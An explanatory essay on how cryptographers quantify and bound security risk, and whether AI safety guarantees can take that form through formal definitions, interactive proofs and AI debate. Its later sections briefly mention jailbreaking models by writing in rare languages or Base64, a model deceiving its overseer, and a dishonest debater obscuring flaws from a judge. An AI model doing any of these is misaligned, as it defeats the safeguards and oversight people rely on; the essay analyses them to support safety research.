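If an attacker's chance of breaking a cipher followed the fourth row, the cipher would satisfy the definition even though the chance is 1 in 2,500 at 128 bits. A cipher whose failure rate followed the last row would not satisfy it, though the rate at 128 bits is 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ and nothing with that probability will ever happen. The fourth function eventually becomes smaller than the last one, but only when the key is nearly five million bits long. Boneh and Shoup describe the intuitive idea as a chance so small that for all practical purposes it may as well be zero, and they warn that the formal definitions model this idea "only very crudely".

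Many real ciphers don't have a security parameter that anyone can raise. A block cipher scrambles data in blocks of a fixed size, and the most common one, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), allows only keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, so it makes no sense to ask what happens to AES as *n* goes to infinity. Rogaway says the early fondness for such questions helped divide theorists from practitioners, who at one time went to separate conferences and ignored each other. In *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, Bellare (1999) says that practitioners want to know how many cycles of computing a scheme can withstand and how long the key should be, and that "polynomials" and "negligible probabilities" only loosely capture either.

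### Concrete security

Bellare and Rogaway popularised an alternative that does not involve infinity. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000; first presented in 1997) develops it for ciphers in which the sender and receiver share a key. One of the paper's definitions is a game. The attacker submits pairs of messages of equal length, and an opponent who holds the key encrypts either the left-hand message every time or the right-hand one every time. The attacker must work out which.

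The attacker's advantage is the probability that it answers "right" when the opponent encrypts the right-hand messages, minus the probability that it answers "right" when the opponent encrypts the left-hand messages. An attacker that guesses by tossing a coin has an advantage of 0, and one that is always correct has an advantage of 1. If the two cases are equally likely, an attacker with an advantage of 0.1 is correct 55% of the time instead of 50%.

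A statement of concrete security gives the largest advantage that any attacker can get within separate limits on running time, the number of encryptions the attacker may request and the amount of data in them. Bellare and colleagues keep these limits separate because computing on your own machine is usually much easier than getting a stranger to encrypt things for you. They also add the length of the attacker's program to the running time, so a huge table of precomputed answers in the program counts towards that limit.

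A scheme is (*t*, ε)-secure if no attacker with budget *t* can get an advantage greater than ε. The George Mason University slides give a (2¹²⁰, 2⁻⁴⁰)-secure cipher as an example. An attacker who had performed 2⁶⁰ operations every second since the Big Bang would still have an advantage of less than one in a trillion against it.

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so an attacker who tries 2⁸⁰ of them has a 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸ chance of finding it, or about 1 in 280 trillion. A million machines, each making a trillion guesses a second, would take two weeks to make 2⁸⁰ guesses and about 11 trillion years to try every key.

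People often combine the attacker's budget and chance of success into one number, the bits of security. A scheme has *k* bits of security if breaking it takes about 2ᵏ operations. A more careful definition requires that, for every attack, the budget divided by the chance of success be at least 2ᵏ. For the guesses above, the ratio is 2⁸⁰ divided by 2⁻⁴⁸, which is 2¹²⁸. A single guess gives the same ratio, because it succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. So "128 bits of security" implies a probability only for a given budget. An attacker who can perform 2⁸⁰ operations has at most a 2⁻⁴⁸ chance of success, which rises to at most 1 in 256 with 2¹²⁰ operations.

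Concrete security also leaves open whether 2⁻⁴⁸ is small enough. Rogaway acknowledges this and says that the user of a scheme will decide, without any formal definition, which attackers are reasonable and which advantages are insignificant. Boneh and Shoup suggest 10,000 computers running for ten years as the upper limit for a determined and wealthy attacker. That limit is modest today, since one large data centre has far more machines. Raising it wouldn't change the mathematics, but someone has to keep revising the figure.

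### A risk that grows with use

A concrete bound can also show how security wears out. Bellare (1999) gives the example of a scheme called CBC MAC, which uses a block cipher to attach a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect tampering. An attacker who has seen *q* tagged messages, each *n* blocks long, can forge a tag for a new message with probability at most

ε + (3*q*²*n*² + 1)/2ˡ

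where *l* is the number of bits in a block and ε is the chance of catching the underlying cipher behaving in a way that isn't random. (Here *n* is the length of the message and has nothing to do with the security parameter.)

Leaving ε aside, the bound for an older cipher with 64-bit blocks is about 1 in 1,400 after 65,536 messages of 1,024 blocks each. Doubling the number of messages quadruples the bound, and after two million messages it is 75%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. With 128-bit blocks, the bound after the first 65,536 messages is about 2⁻⁷⁴.

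The bound grows with the square of the number of messages because the risk comes from coincidences between pairs of messages, and doubling the messages roughly quadruples the pairs. Multiplying a constant risk per message by the number of messages would badly understate this growth. Bellare cites known attacks that break the scheme after about 2 to the power *l*/2 messages, or four billion for a 64-bit block, so the bound isn't just excessive caution.

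Concrete bounds also distinguish schemes that look equally good in the asymptotic theory. Bellare and colleagues compared several ways to encrypt a long message with a block cipher. One of them, cipher block chaining, adds a term to the attacker's advantage that grows with the square of the amount of data, even if the cipher is ideal. Counter mode has no such term. All the advantages are negligible functions for a suitable family of ciphers, but a designer choosing a method would want to know about the difference.

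### Numbers written into standards

People who write standards have to choose actual numbers. One example is Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), a widely used method of encrypting messages and protecting them from tampering. Each message under a given key needs its own initialisation vector (IV), a string of bits that doesn't have to be secret but mustn't repeat. NIST, the US standards institute, warns in its GCM standard that a single repeat may let an attacker forge messages, and that avoiding one is almost as important as keeping the key secret. The standard requires the probability of any repeat during the life of a key to be no more than 2⁻³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion.

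If the sender picks IVs at random, NIST also limits each key to 2³² messages. With 96-bit IVs, that many messages form about 2⁶³ pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻⁹⁶. The chance of a repeat is about 2⁻³³, just under the limit of 2⁻³². For a million messages, it is about 2⁻⁵⁷.

The limit applies to each key separately, and many keys are in use. If a billion keys were all used up to the limit, the chance of an IV repeating under at least one of them would be about 11%. The standard comes closest to certainty when the sender instead builds IVs from a device number and a counter, which rules out repeats as long as no two devices share a number and no counter restarts.

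Random IVs also reduce security against an attacker who looks for matches instead of guessing the key. John Preuß Mattsson finds in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* that GCM with random IVs provides less than 128 bits of security.

NIST is revising the standard and may set a much stricter limit on the probability of a repeated IV. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version of GCM, with 192-bit IVs, that would allow 2⁶⁴ messages per key and limit this probability to 2⁻⁶⁴. That is four billion times as many messages as today, with a probability limit four billion times lower.

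Internet protocols limit how much data one key may protect. TLS 1.3, the protocol behind secure web pages, allows about 24 million full-size records, or nearly 400 gigabytes, on a connection that uses AES with GCM. This limit keeps the attacker's advantage at around 2⁻⁵⁷. QUIC, a newer protocol that carries much web traffic, allows 2²³ packets (about eight million) with the same cipher. The two computers must switch to a new key before they exceed QUIC's limit, and switching takes only an instant.

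The smallest probabilities by far are those of ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public line. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) approves three versions, which experts believe will resist even quantum computers. Because ML-KEM adds random noise to its calculations, the two sides can end up with different keys even when neither makes a mistake. PQShield (2026), a cryptography company that evaluated ML-KEM, puts the probability of this at 2⁻¹³⁹ to 2⁻¹⁷⁴ per exchange, depending on the version, and calls it negligible. Even at 2⁻¹³⁹, if eight billion people each made a billion exchanges a second for a billion years, the chance of a single failure would be about 1 in 3 million.

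The calculations behind those rates rely on unproved assumptions about the noise. The proved limits are much weaker, at 2⁻⁸⁰ for the middle version and 2⁻⁹⁵ for the largest. The difference hardly matters for ordinary users, since 2⁻⁸⁰ is about one in a trillion trillion.

Cryptographers also customarily use the figure 2⁻⁴⁰ for failures that depend on luck and can happen only once per run of a protocol. For example, one party may have to answer a random challenge that a cheat would pass with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, however fast the cheat's computer. Rogaway and the George Mason University slides both use 2⁻⁴⁰ as an example of a small advantage. The figure is a convention that nobody derives from the harm a failure would do.

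| Event | Probability | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated IV in GCM | at most 2⁻³² | the life of one key |
| Repeated IV in the proposed wide GCM | at most 2⁻⁶⁴ | the life of one key |
| Attacker's advantage in TLS 1.3 | about 2⁻⁵⁷ | one connection |
| Failed key agreement in ML-KEM | 2⁻¹³⁹ to 2⁻¹⁷⁴ | one exchange |
| One-off statistical failure | 2⁻⁴⁰, by custom | one run of a protocol |

### Why the numbers differ so much

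These probabilities differ partly because they cover different amounts of use. GCM's 2⁻³² covers up to 2³² messages, an average of 2⁻⁶⁴ per message, while ML-KEM's 2⁻¹³⁹ covers a single exchange. GCM's per-message average is still about 2⁷⁵ times ML-KEM's figure.

How much harm a failure does can't explain the rest of the difference between the two limits, because GCM has the looser limit even though its failure can do more harm. When an ordinary ML-KEM exchange fails, the two computers just have to connect again. A repeated IV in GCM can let somebody forge messages until the key is replaced.

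An attacker's ability to cause failures matters more. In GCM, the honest sender picks the IVs, so an attacker can only wait for one to repeat. In ML-KEM, anyone who has the recipient's public key can produce encrypted keys on their own hardware and send only those with unusually bad noise, which are the most likely to fail. Each failure can reveal a little about the recipient's private key. The failure rate therefore has to be much lower than it would if failures happened only by accident.

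Opinions differ on how large that margin is. A draft guide to ML-KEM at the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists these failures among "issues that are likely not a concern". But the published rates are for honestly produced messages, so they don't directly give the chance that a patient attacker will find one that fails.

The 2⁻⁴⁰ convention shows the effect of retries even more clearly. One chance in a trillion is very safe if a cheater needs a live opponent for each attempt and the opponent quits after the first failure. But a cheater who could privately test a billion attempts a second would expect to succeed in about 18 minutes. QUIC's designers relied on the same difference. A forger has to send each attempt to the receiver, which can count the failures and must close the connection if there are more than 2⁵² with AES-GCM. Nobody can count an attacker's offline guesses against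 a stolen ciphertext, so the key itself has to be long enough to withstand them.

Some of the difference comes from how low a probability designers could achieve with little overhead. With four billion messages and random 96-bit IVs, the lowest achievable limit is about 2⁻³². Doubling the IV to 192 bits adds only 12 bytes to a message, and NIST can then set a limit of 2⁻⁶⁴ and still allow far more messages.

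## What a cryptographic guarantee depends on

A guarantee that an attacker's advantage is at most ε is nearly always conditional. Cryptographers prove that if a certain mathematical problem is too hard for anyone with a given amount of computing power, then no attacker with a similar amount can gain an advantage greater than ε. They usually prove this by showing how to turn any successful attack into a program that solves the problem.

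Goldwasser and Micali's encryption is a simple case. The public key includes a number *N*, which is the product of two secret primes. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number and transmits the remainder after dividing by *N*. To send a 1, the sender transmits a number that isn't the remainder of any square but passes the same quick tests. When *N* is 15, 1 and 4 stand for 0, while 2 and 8 stand for 1. A real *N* has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a fast way to tell the two kinds of number apart without the primes. Anyone who could read the messages could also tell these numbers apart, so if telling them apart is hard, reading the messages is hard too.

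A program that uses an attack on the scheme to solve the underlying problem can be inefficient. If it has to run the attack a million times, the attack could be a million times faster than the best solution to the problem without contradicting the assumption that the problem is hard. The scheme might then have about 20 fewer bits of security than the problem.

Nobody has removed the condition. A proof that short-key encryption resists every efficient attacker would also settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open in early December 2026. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* that even if the answer were yes, the effect on encryption would depend on how efficiently those problems could be solved. A method that took *n*¹⁰⁰ steps would need 2⁷⁰⁰ steps at *n* = 128.

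### What ε leaves out

The probability that somebody will break a scheme can be far higher than ε. The bound holds only if the problem is hard, the attacker does nothing outside the model in the proof, and the software works as specified. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the problem is easy, for example, would be about a billion times larger than 2⁻⁴⁰.

Mistakes in software can be just as damaging. From 2006 to 2008, a faulty edit to the encryption library in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, left only 32,768 possible keys of each type and size on a given kind of machine. An attacker could try them all, no matter how hard the underlying mathematical problem was.

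A sound cryptographic method can also fail when its assumptions don't hold. In November 2026 the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson wanted to prove that he knew the title of an unpublished paper without revealing it. He posted a hash of the title, a string computed from it that nobody can feasibly reverse if the input is unpredictable. According to *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), Michael DeBono recovered the title with the help of two AI models, basically by guessing every plausible one. This worked because a paper's title is much easier to guess than a random key, not because the hash function was flawed.

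### Two assumptions that fell

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key and a candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Its security depended on the difficulty of a problem about maps between elliptic curves, and cryptographers had studied the idea behind it since 2011. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE for another round of evaluation. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. That version was supposed to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key.

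SIKE made some extra points on the curves public so that two people could arrive at the same key. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to reconstruct the secret from those points. As far as anyone knows, the general problem, without the extra points, is still hard. The attack showed that the security proof depended on a condition that had always been false, but it didn't expose an error in the proof itself.

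The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a much more widely held assumption. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The solver has to find values that satisfy every condition or show that none exist. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, there is some fixed δ above zero for which no algorithm can solve every large puzzle in fewer than 2 to the power δ*n* steps. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an AI-generated algorithm that, for every δ above zero, takes fewer steps than this once *n* is large enough.

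This doesn't make 3-SAT easy. An algorithm that took 2 to the power *n*/log₂ *n* steps, for instance, would refute the hypothesis but still need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a thousand variables. The refutation doesn't break everyday encryption either. A search for an AES key, written as a 3-SAT puzzle, has thousands of variables, so even a much better 3-SAT algorithm may be slower than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. RSA, an older system that relies on the difficulty of factoring, has stayed in use for decades despite attacks that take less than exponential time. Its users chose longer keys, and NIST rates a 3,072-bit RSA key as roughly equal in strength to a 128-bit AES key.

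The refutation removes the support for many results that assumed the hypothesis. It has also helped researchers find slightly faster attacks on some of the lattice problems that post-quantum encryption relies on. These attacks run on ordinary computers.

### The lattice attack of November 2026

ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for agreeing on a key, relies on a problem called learning with errors. The secret is a list of numbers, and the public key contains many sums of multiples of those numbers, each with a small random error. Anyone could find the secret by solving simultaneous equations as taught in school if there were no errors, but that method combines the errors until they are too large for the answer to be recovered. The problem is equivalent to finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

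ML-KEM saves space and time by giving the multipliers a pattern, so that 256 numbers determine a whole 256-by-256 block. The width of a block is the degree, *n*, and the number of blocks along each side is the rank, *k*. Lattices built this way are called module lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks don't use the pattern, which amounts to treating module lattices as if they were as hard to break as unstructured ones.

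On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. An internal research version of Claude, the company's AI model, found the algorithm, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). Three companion papers contained results that support the security of lattice encryption.

For a fixed rank, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm takes at most *n*ᶜ steps for some fixed *c*, but here the exponent grows with log *n*. The table compares simple examples of each kind of growth, ignoring the constants a real algorithm would have.

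| *n* | Polynomial: *n*⁵ | Quasi-polynomial: *n* to the power log₂ *n* | Exponential: 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2²⁵ | 2²⁵ | 2³² |
| 256 | 2⁴⁰ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2⁸⁰ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

The quasi-polynomial example exceeds *n*⁵ once *n* is above 32, and it eventually exceeds every other fixed power of *n*. An attacker limited to polynomial time can't finish such an attack when *n* is large, so the attack doesn't violate the formal definition of security. But security grows far more slowly with *n* than cryptographers believed. To make an attacker perform 2²⁵⁶ steps, a designer would need *n* = 65,536 in the third column but only *n* = 256 in the last.

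The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, published a statement on the same day. Anthropic had shared the results with several CIRG members two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as *n* to the power poly(*k*) × log *n*, where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in the rank. Against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and of ML-DSA, the matching standard for digital signatures, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Guessing the 256-bit key that ML-KEM produces would take far fewer.

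The attack's effect also depends on how the standards scale. All three versions of ML-KEM keep *n* at 256 and raise *k* from 2 to 3 to 4, and the attack gets exponentially slower as *k* rises. The review group calls the attack's significance asymptotic, meaning that security would grow much more slowly than expected if someone scaled the standards up by raising *n*.

Before the paper came out, Aaronson wrote that these structured problems could no longer be expected to be hard for quantum computers, although the attack was impractical. He later added that the attack's effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone could improve how it scales with the rank. In a Reuters report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Anthropic said that the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards. NIST (2026) assessed the work and remains confident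 in them. These positions are compatible because known attacks require no less computation than before at the key sizes people use, but there is now less reason to think that the pattern is harmless. The review group expects improvements to the attack soon and doesn't know whether they will make real keys easier to break.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA (2026), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, issued a more urgent warning about different cryptography. It told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some systems in use, and the agency described a "significant threat" to those protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said the advances did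 not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

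None of these announcements names an affected algorithm. The NSA's technical advisory lists algorithms that operators should look for, and Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the list which ones are weaker than people thought. This is an engineer's informed guess, because the list covers algorithms the agency hasn't approved, whether or not anyone has just found a flaw in them. The companies are also withholding their methods, so outsiders can't work out what resources an attack would require. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA briefed, called the discovery new and valid.

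An assumption's age is some evidence that it holds. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) notes that mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years. SIKE's problem had received about a decade of attention. But this evidence comes from the failures of past attackers, so it is weaker against an attacker who is much better at mathematics.

### How cryptographers prepare for a broken assumption

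The simplest precaution is a safety margin. Ten extra bits of security offset a thousandfold improvement in attacks, and twenty offset a millionfold improvement. The review group recommends the highest security level that each application can support. AES also has a margin in the number of rounds it uses to scramble data, which is ten with a 128-bit key. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how close they can get to breaking the full cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a new attack of this kind, which affects no system in use.

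A security margin helps prevent failure, so it is useful even when a failure would not be survivable. But it only protects against gradual progress in attacks. Castryck and Decru's attack broke even the largest version of SIKE in less than a day.

Hybrid schemes protect against the sudden collapse of one encryption method. The two computers agree on a key with each of two methods and mix the results, so an attacker has to break both. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on web traffic in 2019, they paired it with an older method, so the later break of SIKE didn't by itself expose that traffic. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, usually in a hybrid, according to Martin. The NSA used to advise against hybrids but now permits one, which Valsorda attributes to its hurry to move people to post-quantum encryption.

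A hybrid stays secure unless both halves fail. If each half has a 5% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 400. If the failure of one gives the other a 50% chance of failing too, the chance rises to 1 in 40. A single discovery is more likely to break both halves if they rely on the same kind of mathematics. The review group encourages hybrids that combine different mathematical foundations and wants standards bodies to approve more varied designs, so that users have more alternatives.

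Cryptographers also invite people to attack their schemes in public. A break is harmless if it comes before anyone depends on the scheme, as it did when NIST's competition eliminated SIKE. Failed attacks are useful too. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and the review group counts this as meaningful evidence for their security. The group asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. This approach works only if the failures happen in tests, where they do no damage, and the tests resemble real use.

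The last precaution is to build systems whose encryption can be replaced quickly. Knodel describes cryptography as designed around the possibility that it will become obsolete. Replacement only helps if someone learns of the break and switches methods before the damage is too great. Switching has its own risks, and Ryan advised people already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed mistake was a greater danger than the new attack.

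Even in cryptography, switching to a new algorithm can't repair every failure. Adversaries are already recording encrypted messages to decrypt later, and a new algorithm can't protect messages they have already copied. According to SMBlog, the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. Some devices also have a built-in method for checking that their software is genuine, and that method may be impossible to update, so the NSA wants buyers to insist on quantum-resistant versions before buying the hardware.

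## Whether an AI system can meet the cryptographic definition

To give a cryptographic guarantee for an AI model, a developer would have to say something like "No attacker with a budget of 2⁸⁰ operations can get this model to help with a biological weapon, except with probability 2⁻⁴⁰." Nobody can truthfully say that today, because a cipher's guarantee has five components and AI systems have only parts of some of them.

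| Ingredient | In a cipher | In an AI system | What would have to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact definition of failure | The attacker tells two encrypted messages apart | Missing for catastrophes, present for some narrow tasks | A test for harm that gives a clear answer for any output |
| Model of the attacker | Sees ciphertexts and may request more | Partly present for human attackers, weak for a model with harmful aims | A full list of what the attacker can see and change |
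| Budget for the attacker | Computing steps and messages | Partly present for human attackers | Evidence that harm takes a known amount of effort |
| Parameter that lowers the risk | Key length | Missing | A safeguard that cuts the risk by a known factor each time someone strengthens it |
| Tested hardness assumption | A problem that has resisted attack for decades | Missing | A precise claim about what an AI can't do, which outsiders can safely try to refute |

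A program can check whether somebody has broken a cipher, but a catastrophe happens outside the computer, perhaps months after the output that led to it. Exact definitions are possible for narrower failures. For example, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FIDES, which labels every piece of data an AI agent handles and applies fixed rules about where data with each label may go. A computer can then enforce a rule against sending confidential data to outsiders, provided the labels are right.

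For a person attacking a model, a budget is easy to state as a number of prompts or an amount of computing time. It is much harder to set one when the model itself might be the adversary, because the developer knows how much computing power the model uses but not how much it would need to deceive an overseer. A more capable AI may find a successful deception in far fewer steps than a weaker one, whereas trying 2⁸⁰ keys takes 2⁸⁰ guesses however clever the attacker is.

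AI also has nothing like key length in cryptography, where each extra bit halves the chance of guessing the key. Developers can add safety training and monitoring, but nobody knows a rule by which each addition halves the chance of catastrophe. Making the model larger may even increase the danger.

People attack AI models all the time, but they rarely test a precise hardness assumption, and the ones they do test tend to fail. For instance, training a model to refuse harmful requests in English does not ensure that it will refuse them in other forms. Villa and colleagues point out that attackers get round such training by writing in a less common language or in Base64, a way of encoding data as text.

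### A formal definition of security for AI

Villa and colleagues try to give AI the kind of definitions that cryptographers use. They describe an AI system as two procedures, one that learns a model from data and one that uses the model to turn a prompt and its context into a result. A yes-or-no condition, φ, determines whether the result is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless. For example, if a user asks when the next meeting is, the answer "it is the one after the current meeting" is correct but fails φ because it is useless.

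A system is *p*-complete if, without an attack, its results satisfy φ with probability at least *p* for every efficient procedure that supplies the prompts. The definition of security adds an attacker with a stated set of powers, such as inspecting the model or tampering with its training data. The attacker wins if the result does not satisfy φ. Its advantage is its probability of winning minus (1 − *p*), the failure rate already allowed without an attack. A system is ε-secure if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε.

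The total risk can be large even when ε is small. If *p* is 95% and the best attacker can make the system fail 5.1% of the time, the advantage is only 0.001, but about one answer in twenty is still unacceptable. A guarantee against catastrophe would have to limit both ε and the baseline failure rate, 1 − *p*.

Villa and colleagues also say that nobody can implement φ as a program. Their definition therefore has the form of a cryptographic one, but someone else must define what counts as failure.

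They define safety as preventing unintended harm from the model's own shortcomings, and security as stopping malicious actors other than the model. Harm from a model that deliberately pursued harmful aims would fit neither definition well. The model's harmful answers would still fail φ, but the attacker in the security game is an outsider, so limiting that attacker's powers does not limit the model's.

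One of the paper's theorems covers a system in which a "creative" AI proposes results that meet one requirement, such as being helpful, and a "boring" AI rejects those that fail another, such as being harmless. Because each part handles a different requirement, their failure rates add. If one part is right at least 99% of the time and the other at least 98%, the whole system is right at least 97% of the time. The failure rates would multiply if the parts were independent safeguards against the same failure. With twenty such parts at 99% each, the theorem would guarantee only 80%.

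Another result shows that demanding a negligible risk can make an AI useless. Suppose we require that an attacker who knows two possible versions of the training data, differing in one item, can tell which one the developer used with an advantage of at most ε. If a model is trained to recognise cats and dogs from *n* labelled pictures, reversing one label can then change its behaviour only slightly. But after all *n* labels have been reversed one at a time, a good model would have to call every cat a dog. The model can therefore be right with probability at most 1/2 + *n*ε, assuming that the training method has no built-in information about which label means cat.

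With 1,000 pictures and an ε of 2⁻⁴⁰, the model does hardly better than a coin toss. If ε rises to 1 in 2,000, the bound allows a perfect classifier. Villa and colleagues conclude that protecting every training item is excessive and that developers should identify which items are confidential.

Other researchers have proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient filter can catch every harmful output of every possible model.

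### What 100 rounds of questioning prove

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a stronger prover who may be lying. Carlson (2021) proposes in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* that people use such proofs to check the first AGI, and that each generation of AGI use them to check the next.

Carlson explains the idea with a textbook example. A prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two wallets are different colours. The verifier holds them behind her back, decides at random whether to swap them, and then asks the prover which is which. If the wallets look the same to the prover, he can only guess and will be right half the time.

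A false claim therefore survives one round with probability 1/2 and *k* independent rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is called the soundness error. It is about 1 in 1,000 after ten rounds and 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, after a hundred. The number of rounds works like a key length, since each extra round takes little work and halves the error.

The soundness error falls this fast only if every round has a good chance of exposing the lie. If only one question in a million would expose it, a hundred random questions would miss it 99.99% of the time. The soundness error is the chance that a false claim passes, not the chance that a claim is false given that it passed. If 99% of provers' claims are false, about 9% of the claims that pass ten rounds are still false, though the difference between the two chances hardly matters after a hundred rounds.

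A more serious problem is that the formal statement may not capture what the verifier cares about. Suppose both wallets are green but one has a scratch. The prover can tell them apart by the scratch, so he will pass all 100 rounds. The test shows that the wallets look different to him, but the verifier wanted to know whether their colours differ.

Carlson's scheme for AGI has the same weakness. It gives each basic rule in the AI's control system its own prime number, and represents a behaviour by the product of the rules that led to it. In one example, the number 31 is assigned to a step in a robot's decision tree that checks whether a task is ethical. A path to that step has the number 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. A verifier can divide by 31 to confirm that the path includes the ethics check, but can't tell from this whether the robot got the ethics right. Today's language models don't have a decision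 tree to number, because their behaviour comes from billions of learned weights.

Carlson accepts that nobody can yet state ethical axioms precisely in general, and calls the methods "necessary but not sufficient". But Carlson also suggests that a company could sell safe AGI with a failure rate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and insure it, because the odds are rigorously calculated. Those odds are only the probability of accepting a false formal statement. If there is a 1% chance that the statement omits a fatal behaviour the AI has, more rounds of questioning can't reduce that 1%.

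### Debate between AI systems

Many questions about AI behaviour depend on human judgement, which nobody can write out as a program. Theorists treat it as a black box that answers questions, and some of the most powerful theorems about interactive proofs fail when a computation has to consult such a box. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed adding a second AI that argues for the opposite answer, with a person judging the debate.

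In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that the person judging a debate may have to check only one step of an argument. One debater writes out the whole argument, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater does little more work than the argument requires, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

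The theorem also has a version for human judges who don't always give the same answer. In that version, the honest side wins each debate with probability at least 3/5. If the debates are independent, taking the majority result of 1,400 debates cuts the chance of a wrong verdict below 2⁻⁴⁰. The theorem requires that if the probability of every human answer shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* times that amount.

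The number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument as long as *K* stays fixed. But with *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step. A tighter analysis would probably lower that figure, but a theorem about growth rates is a poor guide to how many judgements a real debate would need, just as it is a poor guide to how safe a 128-bit key is.

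The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that a person with enough time could check the whole written argument. The paper left open whether debate still works when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

Dropping the requirement to write everything out leads to the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so difficult that an honest opponent can't find the flaw, even when both know there is one. Debate's supporters had hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. This was the closest thing the field had to a hardness assumption, but it failed in early experiments.

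*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob gives a probability that each part is true. Alice must then pick a probability that she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If her argument has a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can give low probabilities to many parts, and the argument fails because Alice can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. However, Bob can also defeat a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities would overturn it.

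An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of when an argument is stable enough. Three researchers who have since become co-authors found and fixed it. The corrected guarantee holds on average over many questions, which is weak protection if a single wrong answer could be catastrophic.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which the same three researchers helped write, gives a stronger result, a protocol that works for every individual question. In its example, Alice argues that most of the papers in a field support some assumption by claiming that two-thirds of them do. If most don't, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie by checking a random paper from her two-thirds. If Alice claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn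 her conclusion, so Bob can object that her argument is too fragile, and she loses.

Each part of an argument may itself need to be broken into smaller parts. With five levels and a 1 in 4 chance at each, Bob finds a false statement with probability at least 1 in 1,024 per run. About 28,400 runs reduce the chance of missing the lie to 2⁻⁴⁰. If each part split into 99 at every level, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better.

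So debate has a parameter that lowers the risk, but the calculation treats the human judge's answer as true by definition. If the judge instead made a random mistake once in 1,000 judgements, an honest Alice would lose about 28 of her 28,400 runs, and a rule that rejects her after one loss would reject nearly every true claim.

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits to settle a question that a circuit of *s* logic gates could answer, or about 43 bits for a trillion gates. This result assumes all-powerful debaters and a question with a precise mathematical definition.

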